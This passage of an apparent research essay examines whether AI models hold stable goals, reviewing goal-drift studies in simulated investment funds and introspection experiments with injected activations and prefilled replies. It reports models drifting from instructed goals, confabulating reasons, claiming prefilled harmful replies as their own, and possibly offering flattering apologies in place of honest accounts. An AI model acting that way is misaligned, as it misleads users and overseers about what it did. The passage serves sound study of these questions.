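The example shows why variance alone cannot establish that a system lacks a stable goal. Suppose we score each evening 0 if the driver goes to her new house and 1 if she goes to the old one. If she slips on 4 evenings out of 20, her average is 0.2, her bias² is 0.04 and her variance is 0.16, so variance accounts for 80 per cent of her error. If she slips on 16 evenings out of 20, her bias² is 0.64 and her variance is still 0.16, so the share falls to 20 per cent. Going by this measure, we would now think she was steadily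 pursuing the old house, although she meant to go to the new one every time.

The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, objects to the definition on similar grounds. By this measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, as is a broken model that always gives the same answer. A model that almost never fails could still count as highly incoherent if its few failures were random. RobertM also distinguishes being unable to reach a goal from not being inclined to pursue it. The small networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they could not follow the procedure, which tells us little about what a more capable system would aim at. RobertM adds that the paper's abstract emphasised the results in which larger models were less coherent, although most of its experiments showed no change or the opposite.

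In a reply to the post, the researchers accepted some of these points, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" instead. The researchers also noted that the experiments did not examine whether the errors *within* one run are consistent with one another. This matters for intention because a system might take up a different goal each time it runs and pursue it competently until it finishes. Its results would vary between runs, but in each run it could be doing exactly what it intended.

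The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about long reasoning. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make more of them look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at a single question does not rule this out, because it still compares short arguments with long ones.

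Another of the paper's experiments suggests a better way to tell a system with an unsteady goal from one with a steady goal and unsteady execution. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. If a system's runs scatter evenly around the right result, as model B's do, averaging them recovers that result, and something in the system is keeping the scatter centred. This is weak evidence of a goal, since a broken clock that jumps at random around noon is also right on average. A system with a goal should also reduce its own errors when it has a chance to notice them.

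Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts: the gap between what a model does on average and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the designers intended. They think the second gap was negligible in their experiments because the tasks had clear right answers. Where it is not negligible, they expect it to dominate as models improve, since a more capable model follows its training signal more closely, including the signal's mistakes. Such a model would depart from its designers' goal by successfully doing what training had rewarded.

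### Losing the goal over a long task

An agent may start out pursuing the right goal and end up acting on another, which researchers call goal drift. Most studies of drift give the agent its goal in written instructions, so they measure departures from those instructions, not from a goal built in by training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of an imaginary investment fund and instructed them either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The available shares forced a choice between the two. Over many simulated quarters, the models received news and emails that pushed them towards the other goal, though none directly told them to change goals.

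The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. For example, a model that put 80 per cent of its money into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it had a drift of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models' drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

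In another version, the models first had to pursue profit as a temporary means and then return to reducing emissions. They did worse at this, especially after a long first phase. Most of them bought the right shares more reliably than they sold the wrong ones, so they drifted more by failing to act than by acting. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs of this kind, although it kept a few that it should have sold.

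When Arike and colleagues asked the models at the end which goal they were following, the models' answers matched what they had done. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, usually named a goal that differed from its instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This suggests that by the end, GPT-4o mini's original goal no longer guided what it did or what it said it was doing, which is more than a failure to carry out that goal.

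But the emails make it hard to tell whether the agent lost its goal or changed its mind. A human manager who received a stream of complaints from pension funds might reasonably decide that her employer's priorities had changed, and buying profitable shares would then carry out her new intention. A reminder should bring her back if she had merely lost track of the instruction, but she would be more likely to argue if she had decided to change course. The question at the end of the run was too general to separate the two cases, because she would name the new goal in both.

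*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, they hardly drifted in 30 quarters. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted, and could see its whole record, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted across the different versions of the test.

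The models' behaviour after taking over is more revealing than their scores. In the version with a temporary goal, most of them recognised that it was time to switch. They correctly put new money into profitable shares but kept the environmental shares they had inherited, though their instructions were to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, but these models still had the goal, since they identified it and partly acted on it. Their failure resembles that of someone who means to clear a room but carries out only the boxes that arrived that day.

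Some of the apparent drift was misunderstanding. GPT-5 mini often kept the wrong shares when its instructions did not say explicitly that existing holdings counted as part of the budget, but it consistently followed the goal once they did. A model that acts on a misreading of its instructions has made a mistake in judgement, even if it ends up with the same portfolio as a model that forgot what it was doing.

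In a further experiment, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then silently changed its original instructions to require low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. These two failed by the new instructions, but in a sense they did so by sticking too closely to their original goal. Bratman treats resistance to reconsidering as part of having an intention, so their persistence is hardly evidence that they had no intentions. They may also have missed the change, or only been repeating their earlier moves.

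These experiments are limited because they offered only two goals, and the right choice was always fairly obvious. Most models recovered much better from a bad record when Menon and colleagues had them rank patients in a simulated emergency room instead. The models all date from 2024 and 2025, and both studies found large differences between models, so the figures may not carry over to later ones.

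### Slip or habit?

Arike and colleagues investigated the cause of drift by changing the models' context. They first replaced the early part of the run with one long, meaningless message of the same length. The models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. The researchers then kept the messages the models had received but replaced the models' own replies with a repeated line of nonsense. The more nonsense there was, the more the models failed to act on their goal, and those that had drifted most before tended to do worst. This suggests that models drift because they continue the pattern of their earlier behavior. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

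A failure that comes from continuing a pattern can be a slip even if training made it likely. Continuing a pattern resembles habit, and training gives a model that tendency. But the driver's years on the old route also made her wrong turn likely, and it was still a slip. "Habit" describes the cause of an action and "slip" its relation to the agent's intention, so one action can be both.

The CoinRun agent has something like a habit, but it did not slip. Training gave it a strong tendency to run to the end, and nothing suggests that it was also trying to get the coin. The models that kept the inherited shares are better candidates for slips. They named the right goal and followed it with new money, but they continued an existing pattern where the goal required them to break it, as people do in many slips.

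The comparison is imperfect, because the driver formed her habit herself over hundreds of journeys, while the model picked up the pattern from a few dozen steps in another model's record. A model that continues GPT-4o mini's conduct is more like an employee who takes over a colleague's files and carries on in the same way. He may do so absent-mindedly, or he may make a mistake in judgement by taking the old decisions as a guide to what the firm wants.

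Amaya observes that reminders do little to remove a habit, which suggests one way to separate these possibilities. If a clearer instruction corrects a model, as it did for GPT-5 mini, the model had probably misunderstood its task. If the model can state its task correctly but keeps making the same error until its developers train it differently, habit is the better explanation. The error would also be a slip if independent evidence showed that the model was still pursuing the goal at the time.

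The maze allows a similar test. Before writing any reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave an average probability of 0.66 to moving right in decisions where it ended up moving right, compared with 0.14 to moving up or down in decisions where it ended up doing that, so it seems to favour the right from the start. If habit explains why it walks into walls that it can report, most of its moves into those walls should be to the right. They should also become rarer after training in mazes where the way to the goal usually runs left, even if the model gets no better at reporting where the walls are.

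## Can a language model tell what it meant to say?

Researchers have to infer what a model was trying to do from how it handles mazes and share portfolios, whereas we can usually just ask people what they meant to do. When the driver says she meant to go home, we normally believe her.

### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe gave a reason to believe people when they say what they intended. In *Intention*, she held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing it. Someone who writes her name with her eyes shut can tell you what she is writing, but an onlooker has to watch her hand.

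A slip seems to be a counterexample. At the junction, the driver would have said without hesitation that she was taking the road home, and she would have been wrong. She found out where she had gone by seeing the old house. Anscombe considered a similar failure, in which she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut and the chalk leaves no mark. What she calls her knowledge would be the same whether or not the words appeared, so she asked how it could be knowledge of what happens. She answered that the mistake in such a case is in the performance, not the judgement. We can agree that the performance is at fault and still deny that the driver knew what she was doing, since nobody can know something false.

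But the slip is consistent with a narrower claim, that a person can know without observation what she meant to do even when she is wrong about what she is doing. The driver knew all along where she meant to go. When she says "I didn't mean to come here", she isn't inferring this from her route, which suggests the opposite.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

People can also be wrong about what they meant. In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

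Participants noticed the switch immediately in 13 per cent of these trials. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made. One mentioned liking earrings, although the woman they had actually chosen wore none. The explanations of switched choices were about as emotional, detailed and confident as those of real ones. Johansson and Hall called this "choice blindness".

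Politeness probably doesn't fully explain why participants failed to report the switches, because when the researchers asked those who had reported nothing whether they would notice such a switch, 84 per cent said they would. A stronger criticism is that people may be able to access their reasons but not normally do so. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013, an interviewer first helped participants recall how they had made some of their choices. Participants detected 80 per cent of the switches involving those choices. A passing preference between two faces also doesn't commit a person to anything. It would presumably be harder to convince the driver that she had meant to go to her old house, because she had organised her whole evening around going home.

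In 2014, Andreas Lind and colleagues had people name colours aloud while wearing headphones, which sometimes played a recording of their own voice saying a different word. When the timing was right, speakers missed about two thirds of these substitutions, and in 85 per cent of those cases they took the substituted word for their own. People seem to learn what they have said partly by listening to themselves.

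### A word the model did not write

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a comparable experiment on Anthropic's Claude models, which Anthropic first published in 2025. It uses the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For the word "bread", the experiment goes as follows:

1. The researcher asks the model to talk about bread and records its activations just before it replies. Subtracting the average activations for 100 other words leaves a pattern that represents bread.
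2. In a new conversation, the researcher shows the model an unrelated sentence, such as one about a ticking clock, and asks what word it thinks of.
3. Before the model can reply, the researcher fills in "bread" as its answer. In the text of the conversation, this looks just like a word the model wrote.
4. The researcher asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"
5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4, but adds the bread pattern to the model's activations while it processes the sentence, before the inserted answer.

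Without the added pattern, the models usually called the word an accident, which was correct in that they had not produced it. With the pattern, they more often said they had meant it, and they invented a reason. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the model confidently gave a plausible reason. In the other, it tried to explain "bread", remarked that its explanation was odd and backed away from it.

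Lindsey ran this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, varying the strength of the pattern and the layer, or stage of processing, at which it was added. A second model judged whether each answer disavowed the word. Two controls tested whether the content and timing of the added pattern mattered:

| Pattern added | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | The model usually disavows the word |
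| The inserted word | Before the inserted answer | It disavows the word less often |
| A random other word | Before the inserted answer | The effect is smaller, if there is one |
| The inserted word | After the inserted answer, during the question | There is no similar effect |

So disturbing the model was not enough, and neither was having bread active when it answered the question. The models could still copy out the original sentence, so the added pattern had not simply overwritten it.

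Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the largest effect, and many others showed a smaller one. These comparisons use whichever strength and layer worked best for each model, so some of the small effects may be due to chance. Lindsey also warns that the experiments used very few prompts and that models never encounter added patterns in ordinary use.

### A record or an estimate?

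The models could have reached their answers in two ways. A model might use a record of what it was about to say, since it computes what might come next while it processes the sentence, and those computations remain available later. Or it might estimate afterwards how likely the word was, as a stranger reading the conversation might find "bread" an odd response to a ticking clock. In that case, the model's answer would rest on a kind of observation, unlike the driver's knowledge of where she meant to go.

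Lindsey thinks the experiment favours the first explanation, at least for Opus 4 and 4.1. The text was the same with and without the added pattern, so a judgement based only on the text should have been the same too.

This rules out a stranger's judgement, but not every estimate of likelihood. When the model looks back at the sentence, it has to use the activations it computed for that sentence. If these now include a pattern for bread, the model may represent the sentence as partly about bread, and a fresh estimate would make "bread" a likelier response. The controls do not exclude this, because neither a pattern for another word nor one that arrived after the sentence would make "bread" likelier. The copying test shows that the model still had the words of the sentence, but not that it interpreted them as before.

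In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) provide more direct evidence from Llama-3.1-70B, a downloadable model from Meta. They paired open requests, such as thinking of a food and explaining why it is interesting, with specific ones, such as describing haggis. They asked the model to answer and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. After the answer was complete, they replaced the model's stored computations for one request with those for the other.

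When the model had freely chosen a food, swapping in the stored computations from the haggis request could make it report that someone else had begun its answer. This worked in all eight subject areas, though not at every point where the researchers tried it. When they had inserted an opening about haggis, the same swap made the model stop reporting the insertion. In the five areas where they tested this reversal, the probability of a report fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

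They also tested whether the verdict depended on the model's internal representation of surprise, which tracks how unexpected the latest piece of text was. Replacing only the part of the stored computations that affected this representation changed nothing, while replacing the rest had the full effect. This counts against the simplest version of the second explanation, in which the model disowns any text that was unexpected.

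However, the stored computations also represent what the user asked for. An answer about pizza does not fit a request to describe haggis, so the model could have rejected it for that reason, without using any record of its own choice. This mismatch cannot explain every result, because the model also flagged an inserted answer about haggis when the request was for any food. But haggis is an unusual choice, so the model could have flagged that answer because it estimated that it was unlikely.

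Even if the models consult a record, it may not be a record of an intention. Lindsey puts "intentions" in quotation marks and describes them as the model's earlier predictions of its next word, because these predictions determine what it writes. But people can predict their own words without intending them, as when someone expects to mispronounce a name. The rhyming experiments raised the same problem, since features for two incompatible rhymes were active at once. Asvin G. and Lindsey find that models trained as assistants concentrate on very few topics when given an open request, which is closer to having settled on what to write. They also find that such a model becomes less certain of its next words when an inserted opening departs from its usual topic, so it reacts to the change before anyone asks about it.

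### Replications and objections

Most of the later work concerns a related experiment by Lindsey. The researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into it, adds a pattern on some trials, and asks whether it detects anything. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 both noticed the pattern and named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it never reported a pattern when none had been added.

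In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with 821 concepts on two of the largest downloadable models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 per cent. But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Wrong guesses tended to come earlier in the answer than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then make up the content. They compare this with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential 1977 argument that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour.

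Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a smaller Qwen model was more sensitive to content. They removed the injected pattern before asking about it and gave the model a list of nine concepts. With the most helpful prompt, it nearly always identified "programming" and usually "death" and "truth", but it never identified "bread" or "cats". Its reports depended heavily on the prompt. A document explaining how a model might detect an injection raised the rate of correct detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with hardly any more false alarms. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B much less accurate.

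The answers about inserted words depended on which pattern Lindsey added, so detecting an anomaly is not enough to explain them. The question also gives the model the word, so the model only has to check whether it matches something, which may be easier than naming a concept unaided. Lindsey found that the two abilities were most sensitive to different layers, which suggests that they rely on different processes and that evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

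A second objection is that the added pattern only makes a model less sure of its answer. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post reporting tests of 14 downloadable models, found that injections pushed yes-or-no answers towards uncertainty even on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. The models were also about as likely to report an injected thought about oceans when the injected concept was something else as when it was oceans. This might explain some reports of injected thoughts, although *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions a replication in which a model did better than chance on a task without a yes-or-no answer. The objection is weaker against the experiment with inserted words, because a random pattern should have made the models equally unsure. The post also accepts that some models use earlier internal states to decide whether an inserted answer was theirs.

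Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a report counts as introspection in a strong sense only if it depends on something the input does not reveal and the model represents its own state *as* its own. A simple alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number got too high would meet the first condition but not the second. When they used only the prompt to push four downloadable models towards a concept, the models often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. Lindsey acknowledges that the original experiments do not directly demonstrate the kind of representation the second condition requires.

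Models also claim words that are not theirs even when no pattern has been added. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) inserted the start of a reply to a harmful request into the responses of ten open-weight models, then asked the models Lindsey's question. The models claimed the reply as intended in 25.3 per cent of the cases where the insertion had changed whether they refused.

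### What "I did not mean to" is worth

When a model disowns an inserted word, it is disowning something the researcher wrote, not reporting a slip. The case is closer to that of the man who spills his coffee because somebody jiggles his hand. The experiments show at most that a model's disavowal can depend on its earlier internal states, so a disavowal could be informative about a slip.

A model's claim that it did not mean to do something is stronger evidence of a slip if the model rarely makes that claim when it has not slipped. Suppose the booking model buys the nine o'clock ticket, and we think it equally likely that it slipped and that it misunderstood the request. If it says "I did not mean to" after 90 per cent of slips and 80 per cent of misunderstandings, its saying so raises the probability of a slip only from 50 to 53 per cent, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53. If it said so after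 only 20 per cent of misunderstandings, the probability would rise to 82 per cent.

These figures are invented, but there is reason to fear the real ones are closer to the first case. The model can infer that an apology is in order from the traveller's request for seven o'clock and the ticket for nine. Developers also train models on which answers people prefer, and a customer with the wrong ticket may well prefer "I did not mean to" to "I misread your message".

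A better test would use the model's own errors, chosen so that nobody could recognise them from the text. Suppose the traveller asks for any evening flight. The model gives the seven o'clock flight a probability of 95 per cent and the nine o'clock one 5 per cent, and random selection produces "nine". In other runs, with the same request but a different earlier conversation, the model strongly favours nine o'clock and books it. Researchers could then ask the model whether it meant to make each booking, after checking that other readers cannot tell from the conversations which one was unlikely. If the model disowned the unlikely booking much more often than the likely one, its answers would carry information about its earlier state. The unlikely booking would still be a slip only if the model had settled on seven o'clock rather than merely leaned towards it.

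Until models pass a test like this, a model's disavowal is weak evidence of a slip. Its explanation for the slip is even weaker evidence, because both people and models can explain choices they never made. Earlier actions, such as ordering a taxi for the seven o'clock flight, are still better evidence of what someone intended than a later apology.
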